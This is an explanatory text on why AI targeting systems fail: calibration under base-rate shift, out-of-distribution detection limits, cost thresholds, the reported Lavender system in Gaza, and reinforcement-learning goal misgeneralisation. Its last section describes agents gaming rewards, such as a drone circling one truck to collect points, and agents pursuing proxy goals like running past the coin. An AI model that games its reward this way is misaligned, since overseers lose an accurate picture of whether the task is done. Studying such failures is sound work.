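### Calibration

The officer can read a score of 0.83 as an 83 percent chance that the vehicle is a military truck only if the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that 83 percent of the vehicles that score 0.83 are military trucks, and likewise for every other score. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) define calibration relative to a particular sample of data and note that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two samples with different base rates.

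Suppose the detector was calibrated on data in which half the vehicles were military. A score of 0.83 then means odds of 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. If only 1 percent of vehicles are military, the odds are 99 times smaller, and the chance that the vehicle is a military truck falls to just under 5 percent. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the general correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old base rate with the new one. This requires knowing the new base rate but not retraining the detector.

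The officer might try to estimate the share of military traffic, *b*, by counting alerts. On the road with 1 percent military traffic, 590 of 10,000 vehicles set off an alert, which would put the share at 5.9 percent, almost six times the true figure. An officer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them by solving 0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*) = 0.059, which gives the correct 1 percent. But if snow has raised the false-alarm rate to 5.9 percent and there is no military traffic, the count is again 590 and the same correction still gives 1 percent.

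Even with labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled data from the new setting, an analyst cannot tell a change in the base rate from a covariate shift by looking at the data alone, and has to assume one or the other (Tasche, 2023, *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*). González and colleagues tested methods for estimating base rates from unlabelled data. Many that handled a pure base-rate change well were unreliable under other shifts, and none handled every kind of shift in the simulations.

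The solution is to find out what some of the new vehicles really are. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, a report from a conference on AI, describes a similar practice at the US National Security Agency, where analysts could mark each of a system's outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the system learned from the marks. On the drone's road, this would measure how many alerts are false but reveal little about missed trucks, because the system draws no rectangle around them for the officer to mark.

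### Accuracy in the field

Published figures from two military cases show how far accuracy can drop, though both are thinly documented. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described the first case in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and it performed well under ideal conditions. When it got data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

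The 90 percent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured or promised accuracy in the new conditions. The program became poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate, so users couldn't tell from its scores that its answers were unreliable. A stricter confidence threshold would have helped little if the wrong answers scored as highly as the right ones. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which caused most of the errors. The article doesn't give the number of images in the test.

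Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017 to analyse drone video, has produced several figures that seem to conflict:

- Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.
- Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. He writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after they began to find some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.
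- Military Times, in a 2026 article that draws on Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, puts accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility the software's figure was below 30 percent.

These numbers may not measure the same thing. A program could recognise 80 percent of vehicles and still be wrong in most of its alerts if vehicles are rare. For example, if one in every twenty patches of video contains a vehicle and the program raises false alarms on 5 percent of the others, only 46 percent of its alerts would be correct. "Accuracy" reported without a base rate could refer to either the 80 percent or the 46 percent.

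The weather figure is the clearest sign of a covariate shift, because the objects were presumably much the same while the viewing conditions had changed. Military Times gives no bad-weather figure for the analysts, so it is unclear how much worse the software was than people in those conditions. But Kraus writes that during one live raid, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed.

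Maven has changed a great deal since those early trials, and image-recognition software has improved since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now. The Kyiv Independent describes the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the first chance to test the system in a conventional ground war between two armies. Armoured columns and artillery must have been far more common there than in Somalia, so the base rates would have changed as well as the images.

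Liezenga and colleagues reported in 2026 that programs trained on civilian photographs scored low. These low scores also have more than one cause, because both the military vehicles and the settings were new to the programs.

### Why war changes the data

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give two main causes of dataset shift, unrepresentative collection of training data and changes in the environment. War brings both.

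Mary "Missy" Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, traces this kind of failure to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Companies that build self-driving cars can respond by collecting more data. This is harder for armies, which may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little else, and photographs of another country's missile launchers are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. These can add angles and weather, but they may miss conditions the developers didn't think to generate.

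The environment changes faster than people can relabel the training data. Armies change their equipment, front lines move, and smoke and damage alter how vehicles look. A burnt-out truck has a different heat signature from a running one.

Some of the change is deliberate. Armies have long hidden vehicles and built decoys, and new sensors give them more reason to do so. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. How well the same software works can therefore change within a week, depending on what the enemy is doing. Brian Sadler of the US Army Research Laboratory told Breaking Defense that an opponent who knows which data a system was trained on can also guess where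 it will be weak.

A system can cause the shift itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses this effect, known as *performativity*. The standard example is a recommendation system whose suggestions change what people want to watch. In war, if strikes keep hitting green six-wheelers, soldiers will move their supplies in white vans. The detector's success would then lower the proportion of green trucks carrying military supplies and raise it among vehicles the detector labels civilian.

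In his report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel calls the resulting failures *known unknowns*. Developers can be sure that a system will sometimes fail in conflict, because battlefield data vary more than any sample used to build and test it, but they cannot list the failures in advance. In UNIDIR's press release (2021), he said that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems differ from other complex weapons in how wide-ranging and unforeseeable their failures are.

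Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 video demonstration in which a military sensor company showed software that it said could tell military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know about such an error can look out for it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and nobody saw this happen in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the label until after they have fired.

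Some of these failures could have been anticipated, although UNIDIR calls them "impossible to anticipate". Anyone with a list of the Air Force's sensors could have predicted that a program would have to handle a steep viewing angle, and snow is predictable too. But developers can't list every combination of weather, angle, damage and enemy behaviour, and a system that passes a separate test for each condition might still fail when several occur together.

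### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can list the failures in advance, the system might at least recognise when an input is unlike its training data and pass it to a person. Researchers call the recognition step *out-of-distribution detection*. Most methods reuse the trained classifier. Some measure how far the network's internal representation of a new image lies from those of the training images. Others treat an image as unfamiliar when no category gets a high score.

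Li and colleagues argue that neither family of methods measures unfamiliarity. A classifier trained to tell trucks from cars learns only features that separate the two. If a dog happens to share the features the classifier uses to identify trucks, the classifier may label the dog a truck with high confidence. A person sees at once that a dog is neither, but the training did not reward the classifier for representing that difference.

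To test this, they trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then measured whether the distance method could pick out dogs. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the method rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.537, because the network represented dogs much as it represented cats. They tested the score-based methods on fourteen larger models, setting the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images passed too.

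Low scores can also occur when an image shows more than one kind of object, because more than one label could fit. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, are like this, and a score-based method treats them as unfamiliar although they come from the training collection. A truck towing a car on the drone's road could produce the same result.

The obvious repairs helped less than one might expect:

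- Larger networks with more training data did better, but slowly. For one hard set of unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on familiar and unfamiliar examples, which no real user could do, to find the best result possible from the network's features. Even for the largest network, the best result fell more than 5 percent short of perfect.
- Training on an extra category, "anything else", worked when the unfamiliar things in use resembled those in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles and cans. It could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
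- Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images made it worse at recognising familiar things in new conditions, by over 10 percent across the sets they tried.

The last result matters most for the officer, who wants the detector to recognise an army truck in snow but flag a combine harvester, which fits none of its categories. Both images are unlike the training data, so a method that flags everything unfamiliar would also flag the truck, along with every other vehicle on the first snowy morning.

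The rarity of unfamiliar vehicles causes trouble here as well. Suppose the threshold passes 95 percent of familiar vehicles and catches 40 percent of unfamiliar ones, and ten vehicles in 10,000 are unfamiliar. The system will flag four of those ten, along with about 500 ordinary vehicles. The officer would have to check more than a hundred flags for each harvester found, and would probably stop checking.

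### Theoretical limits

Better methods might remove some of these weaknesses, but several mathematical results limit how far improvement can go. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a method trained only on familiar examples can, given enough of them, come close to the best possible result for any unfamiliar inputs it might meet. No method can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The paper also proves that it is impossible in some cases without overlap, and concludes that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

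The reasoning behind the second kind of result resembles the argument about the 64 rules. A new image may lie between two training images. It could be of a familiar kind that the training sample happened to miss, or of an unfamiliar kind that fills the space between familiar images. The training data are identical in both cases, so the method must give the same answer, and it will be wrong in one of them.

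*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result. It proves that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection possible, even if the method may use as many examples as each case requires. Detection does become possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, because a detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, since none can be that close to a training example. As the training set grows, nearly every familiar input falls within τ of some example, so the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged approaches zero. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a sufficient number of examples can be calculated in advance.

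Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties of this sort. Fang and colleagues likewise find that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style. This is reassuring if a vehicle detector receives an X-ray by mistake, but much less so if it sees a civilian lorry of the same make as the army's.

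Fang and colleagues prove that, for simple neural networks and with no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a 640 by 640 colour frame can take only finitely many forms. A system could therefore in principle memorise the familiar inputs, but it would need far more images than anyone could collect.

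The proofs and the experiments both concern inputs that are themselves unfamiliar. When the farmers drive the army's old trucks, the images look like ones the detector has seen many times, so there is nothing to flag. The images are also familiar when only the base rate changes. Software that tracks the daily share of alerts might detect a change, but a person would still have to check some of the vehicles to learn whether the traffic or the detector's error rate had changed.

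## How much a detection matters: scores, costs and thresholds

Suppose the officer's detector is calibrated for the road it monitors, so that 60 percent of the vehicles that score 0.6 are military trucks. The officer still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. It is plenty to justify a second look but may be far too little to justify firing a missile.

### A rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a real threat. A strike goes wrong if the vehicle is harmless, and holding back goes wrong if it is a threat. If C_wrong is the cost of acting wrongly and C_missed the cost of missing a real threat, the expected costs are:

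- for a strike, (1 − *p*) × C_wrong
- for holding back, *p* × C_missed

The strike has the lower expected cost when *p* × C_missed is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, which rearranges to

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for the rule. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so setting the threshold requires comparing a life with a truck, but not putting an absolute figure on either.

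Suppose a designer builds a system to protect a base from vehicle bombs and counts a miss as four times worse than a wrong strike. A commander then uses the same system on a road full of refugees and counts a wrong strike as nine times worse than a miss.

| | Designer | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| C_wrong | 1 | 9 |
| C_missed | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1/5 = 0.2 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Expected cost of striking at 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
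| Expected cost of holding back at 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

At a score of 0.6 the machine fires and the commander would not, although both decisions assume the same 0.6 probability that the vehicle is a military truck. A better detector would give fewer vehicles a score between 0.2 and 0.9, so the two decisions would differ less often, but it wouldn't settle which weighting of the possible errors is right.

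Software often uses a default threshold of 0.5. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes that this is the best choice when both kinds of error have the same cost, so a programmer who keeps the default is assuming equal costs, perhaps without noticing. By contrast, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, lists seven cost ratios in advance, with corresponding thresholds from 0.1 to 0.91, and states which ratio its results use.

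### Correct labels, wrong priorities

The costs also vary between objects with the same label. Earlier, a fuel truck scored 0.71 and an empty lorry 0.93. If C_wrong stays at 9, and missing the fuel truck costs 6 while missing the empty lorry costs 0.5, the thresholds are 9/15 = 0.6 for the fuel truck and 9/9.5 = 0.95 for the lorry. The commander should therefore strike the fuel truck but not the lorry. A system with a single threshold for "military truck" will get at least one of these decisions wrong, even though both labels are correct, because any threshold low enough to let the fuel truck through also lets the lorry through.

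The simple rule also assumes that a correct strike costs nothing. If a strike would harm bystanders whether or not the label is right, call that cost C_side. It adds to the cost of striking in every case, and the threshold becomes

(C_wrong + C_side) / (C_wrong + C_missed).

Once C_side is as large as C_missed, the threshold reaches 1, and even complete certainty about the label doesn't justify the strike. A system that compares a score with a fixed threshold leaves out C_side unless someone has built it in.

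### When a person can check first

Often a third option is to have a person check the detection. If checking costs C_check and the checker is always right, checking is better than ignoring the detection when *p* is above C_check / C_missed, and better than striking when *p* is below 1 − C_check / C_wrong. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out this version, in which two thresholds replace the single one, with human review between them.

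With a checking cost of 0.3, the designer would send every score between 0.075 and 0.7 to a person, and the commander every score between 0.3 and about 0.97. Both would check the vehicle at 0.6, so a low checking cost can hide a large disagreement about the costs of errors. If the checking cost rises to 0.5, the designer's rule fires on the vehicle without a check, while the commander still wants one. At a checking cost of 0.9, neither would check it. Time pressure raises the checking cost, so an army in a hurry has a reason to drop human review regardless of how reliable the machine is.

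### How cost weights enter unnoticed

The commander can question a threshold because it is a number in the settings. Judgements about how serious each kind of error is can also enter the system much earlier, where its users will not see them.

The first place is the training penalty, or *loss function*. The basic penalty, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), treats both categories alike. Engineers who worry about missed trucks can multiply the penalty on truck examples by, say, 4. The network then no longer does best by reporting the true probability *p*. Its lowest penalty comes from reporting

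*q* = 4*p* / (4*p* + 1 − *p*).

The screen now shows a true probability of 0.2 as 0.5, and one of about 0.27 as 0.6. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.9, believing that at most one strike in ten will be wrong, accepts some vehicles whose true probability is only 0.69.

The make-up of the training set can have the same effect. Elkan proved how to change the proportion of negative examples, here civilian vehicles, so that an ordinary training method makes cost-sensitive decisions. To move the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the training set needs a quarter as many civilian vehicles. An engineer might discard three out of four civilian pictures because they look alike, and the system would then behave as if somebody had decided that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm.

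*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) lists reweighting and resampling among the standard techniques, so engineers often do this on purpose. If the people who set the threshold don't know about it, they can count the costs twice or undo a weight they would have wanted. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that users of a calibrated score know how to move the threshold when the costs or the mix of cases change, which is a good reason to leave costs out of training and put them all in the threshold.

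Ranking rules set a threshold implicitly. Suppose staff can deal with fifty vehicles a day and the software lists vehicles by score. The threshold is then the fiftieth vehicle's score, so it falls on quiet days, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad each kind of error is. A threshold *t* is right only if a wrong strike is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore means treating a wrong strike as about 2.3 times as bad as a miss instead of nine times.

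Human labellers are the hardest source of error to correct for. If they are told "when in doubt, mark it military", they may mark every vehicle that seems to have at least a one-in-five chance of being military. The network then learns how likely a labeller is to mark a vehicle as military, so it can give a score of 0.95 to a vehicle that is probably civilian. Recalibrating the scores against the same labels won't expose the error.

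### Categories that are judgements

Some of the categories that matter most in war don't depend on appearance, whereas a military truck usually looks like one. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, published by the Israeli military (IDF, 2024), gives the legal definition of a military objective, which covers objects whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Any other object is a "civilian object", so a house can lose that status because of what someone does inside it. People become lawful targets by belonging to an organised armed group or by "direct participation in hostilities". Civilians who take part are lawful targets only while they are doing so, and whether a man with a crate is taking part may depend on what is in the crate and who is waiting for it. "Hostile intent" depends on what someone plans to do next.

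Sensors record light, heat, sound, radio signals and phone connections, and people with different purposes can produce the same readings. A system that works from sensors must therefore identify a category, such as "threat", by a *proxy*, something observable that tends to go with it. An article in Just Security, an online legal forum, gives examples. A rule might mark any aircraft flying towards a base at over 300 knots as a threat, although airliners also fly that fast. Digging beside a road at night might count as planting a bomb, but in hot countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. A man with a gun may be a farmer guarding his animals.

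Collecting more examples solves only part of this problem. A network would learn from them that road crews dig at night, but only if someone had identified which diggers were road crews. When a road crew and a bomb team produce the same recording, a network cannot learn to tell them apart from it, however much it is trained. Other data, such as an intercepted call, might distinguish them, but a call is also a proxy, though often a better one.

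Soldiers also rely on proxies, because nobody sees intent directly. A sentry judges it from a person's hands, speed and clothing, and frightened or angry sentries judge badly. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes proponents' claim that AI might reduce human error and limit civilian harm, but finds it hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza.

The reply is right about perception, so the case against machines must depend on what happens after the first impression. Wood and Rebera argue that people notice morally relevant features that no rulebook lists, and that if anyone could write this ability down as rules, engineers would probably have built it into machines already. This inference is weak, because networks learn many things that nobody can write down as rules, such as how to recognise a face. But they need correctly labelled examples, and nobody has a large, reliable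 set of those for hostile intent.

Two other differences are easier to defend. A sentry can shout a warning, wait or ask a colleague, but a score is final unless the surrounding procedure includes those steps. A mistaken proxy in a scoring system also affects everyone the system scores, while a sentry's mistaken idea affects only the people who pass one checkpoint.

The law also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when their status is in doubt, as Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, points out. In the rule for acting, this puts C_wrong well above C_missed, although the law doesn't specify by how much.

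### Lavender

Lavender is the best-known case of a system said to score people. The Israeli military has used it in Gaza in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The military accepts that Lavender exists and combines intelligence on people there, but it is disputed whether the system scores them and what officers did with any scores.

The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, reprints most of it and lists the system as "reportedly used". According to the officers, Lavender compared almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with known operatives and rated each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic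 Jihad. This is *pattern-of-life* analysis, which infers what people are from how they move, communicate and associate. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, or changing phones every few months might raise a person's rating. The Lieber Institute at West Point calls indicators of this kind "far from definitive", and people constantly lose and swap phones in a war.

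Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the system, or one with the same technology, uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. Engineers give the program a list of people whom the military already suspects and a far larger group about whom it knows nothing, and the program learns to tell the two apart. Nobody in the second group is a confirmed civilian. If everyone on the list really is a militant, what the program estimates is

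P(on the list | *x*) = P(militant | *x*) × P(on the list | militant, *x*),

where *x* is the data about a person. If the list were a random sample of all militants, the last factor would be a constant, and dividing by it would give the probability that officers want. But one of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. A list made up mostly of senior figures would give high ratings to people who communicate like commanders, and there is no reason why a rating of 90 should mean a 90 percent chance.

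Another source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, because the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely. If so, the program learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. B. said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and the system then flagged police officers and civil defence staff. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) counts changing legal definitions as a form of model drift. In this account, though, the army changed how it used the word while the law stayed the same.

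### A threshold that moved

The head of data science at Unit 8200 said in a 2023 lecture that his team ranked the results and set a threshold for attack. B. said that, under pressure for more targets, the army used a lower threshold on days when too few people scored above the usual one. At its peak, he said, the list reached 37,000 people. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, conclude that the number of available aircraft and bombs set the threshold. They rely on the same kind of press reports, so their conclusion doesn't independently confirm B.'s account. If his account is accurate, Lavender worked like the list of fifty vehicles, and a person's chance of becoming a target depended partly on how many others had scored higher that day.

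Abraham's sources said that the army approved broad use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The figure is less informative than it sounds:

- Abraham first describes the check as one of affiliation with Hamas and later takes it to mean membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so these are different groups, and only the second makes someone a lawful target by membership.
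- It is an average. A list could have 20,000 names that are 97 percent correct and 10,000 that are 76 percent correct and still average 90 percent. A commander with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the whole second group.
- It applies to the threshold and definition in force when staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds the least certain names.

Officers doubted that even a correct label justified the strike. One called junior operatives "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. Two sources said the army nevertheless allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. In the extended formula, this allowance sets the largest acceptable C_side in advance for a whole category of people, regardless of each man's importance.

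### The army's denial

The army rejects this account. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives. According to the fuller text, which the IDF updated in October 2026, an entry in the database can never be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

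These rules contradict the officers' accounts of what the army required, but they can't show what people did in the first weeks of the war. The claim about prediction is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which, according to Human Rights Watch, the same official described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people by their likely association with militants. However, the reporting relies largely on unnamed officers, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two.

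Some defenders accept that the system sped up targeting and argue that it had to. Neustein's (2026) Israeli op-ed, *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, makes this case. As Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises it, she argues that hostages in Gaza and foreign pressure for a short war left no time to check by hand, that slower methods might have made attacks less precise, and that human analysts are biased too. This amounts to saying that C_check was very high. That may explain why an army would skip the check, but an unchecked name still needs a probability above the threshold, and a shortage of time doesn't make a wrong strike any less harmful to the person it kills.

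In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) objects to the whole method. He argues that even a more accurate system makes far more attacks possible, and that judging strikes one at a time shows almost nothing about their combined result. The rule for acting has the same limitation because it weighs each detection separately. At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of a few dozen commanders contains a handful of mistakes, while a list of 37,000 people contains 3,700.

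## Objectives that miss what was intended

The officer can correct a bad threshold by changing one number, but mistakes are harder to correct when the drone also chooses where to fly and what to film. Engineers often build such systems by *reinforcement learning*. A program, the *agent*, tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on what happens next. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that it more often takes actions that lead to a high total reward. The reward is meant to represent what the designers want. An agent can go wrong because the reward represents this poorly, or because training with a good reward still produces an agent that works towards something else.

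### Specification failure and goal misgeneralisation

A *specification failure* occurs when the written objective, rule or reward does not capture what its authors wanted. Suppose the designers give the drone a point for every report of a military truck. The drone finds a parked truck, circles it and reports it forty times, earning forty points for telling the officer about one truck.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even if nothing is wrong with the reward. Suppose the designers give one point for each different truck, which is what the officer wants, but the trucks in the simulator always wait at a bridge. On the real road they are parked in a village. The drone copes with the wind, steers round the trees, flies to the bridge and hovers there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reported the first experiments on failures like this. It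 defines goal misgeneralisation as a case where an agent gets a low reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective. The paper calls the objective expressed by the reward the *intended objective*, and the one that fits the agent's behaviour the *behavioural objective*.

They also suggest a simple test, scoring the unwanted behaviour by the training reward. The circling drone earns a very high reward, while the hovering drone earns none.

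| | Setting resembles training | Setting is new |
|---|---|---|
| Objective matches the intention | The drone finds the trucks. | The drone may still find the trucks. It may also lose its skill, or fly skilfully to the wrong place (goal misgeneralisation). |
| Objective misses the intention | Specification failure in plain view: the drone circles a parked truck and collects points. | Specification failure that training hid: simulated trucks never parked, so the circling starts only over the real road. |

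A specification failure that did not show up in training is easy to mistake for goal misgeneralisation, because in both cases the drone did well in the simulator and badly over the road. The test still distinguishes them, because the circling drone keeps earning points. The distinction matters because the designers of the circling drone have to rewrite the reward, while those of the hovering drone could keep theirs and change the simulator.

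### Lost skill and misdirected skill

A new setting can also make an agent lose its skill. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes a case from ordinary software. In February 2007, the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft reached the International Date Line while crossing the Pacific. The crash knocked out navigation, fuel systems and part of the communications, and the aircraft got home with difficulty. The software had stopped working rather than pursued a wrong goal. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues give an example with a learned agent, in which changing the contrast of the picture is enough to make a game-playing agent lose its abilities.

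To separate the two kinds of failure by behaviour alone, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. Either the path comes from something that pursues a goal *R*, or it comes from a *device*, *d*, which maps situations to actions without any goal. Each possible goal and device gets a prior weight η, and the two explanations give the path these probabilities:

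p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over all goals *R*

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over all devices *d*.

If the reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

The test used a small grid where an agent moves from square to square towards a target, and any accessible square could be the goal. One agent kept going to the square where the target had been during training. The calculation gave it a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, the same as an agent that found the target wherever it was. A third agent, which had memorised one sequence of moves and moved at random when it started from a different square, got a probability of 0.067.

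Researchers can list every possible goal on a grid, but not for a drone over open country, and Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large settings. They also argue that misdirected skill may be more dangerous than lost skill, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes than an incapable one. There are exceptions, since an armed drone that has lost its skill can also kill people. But people usually notice when a drone stalls or crashes, while one that flies smoothly to the bridge looks as if it is working.

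### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random spot. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right had always led to the coin in training.

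The success rate alone can hide this. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent trained with the coin at the right got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels. This is little evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin, since a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent running through a level hits many coins by accident, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided more monsters and lava.

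Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the same behaviour. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But a second network, the *critic*, which estimates during training how much reward the agent can still expect, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and an engineer who used the critic's estimates to predict where the agent was heading would have been wrong.

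In this game, agents went for the coin far more often when it was randomly placed in 2 percent of the training levels, although an agent that ignored it would have lost at most 2 percent of its reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then find them anywhere.

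The problem was harder to correct in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the top right corner during training, and the trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Drone designers therefore can't use these games to determine how varied their simulated roads need to be.

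In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the maze held a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines, so here, as with the fox and the dog, whether the choice is an error depends on what somebody intended.

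The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed its inventory. Similarly, a drone rewarded for locating depots could learn to follow trucks to find them, and then keep following trucks long after it has enough information to locate the depot.

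### When training cannot separate two goals

The bridge and the end of the level are shortcut features, like the metal token on the X-rays, except that here the agent uses them to choose its actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition under which this can happen. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another objective, and S the set of training conditions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if, under every condition in S, the two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies.

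For the drone, let U give one point if the flight ends above an army truck, and let Ũ give one point if it ends above the bridge. If each simulated flight has one army truck, always at the bridge, then the same ways of flying are best under both U and Ũ, so the environment is ambiguous between them. Adding night flights, snow and strong winds does not change this, because the truck is still at the bridge. These additions make the drone a better flyer, which is why a misdirected drone can be so competent. To remove the ambiguity, the designers need flights on which the truck is somewhere else.

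Ambiguity does no harm if the two objectives never conflict in use. Friedl and colleagues therefore say that Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some condition, every policy that is best by Ũ does very badly by U. When the truck is in the village, every flight that is best by Ũ scores 0 by U, though 1 is possible. By their definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it is optimal by U in training but, in new conditions, is optimal by Ũ and very poor by U.

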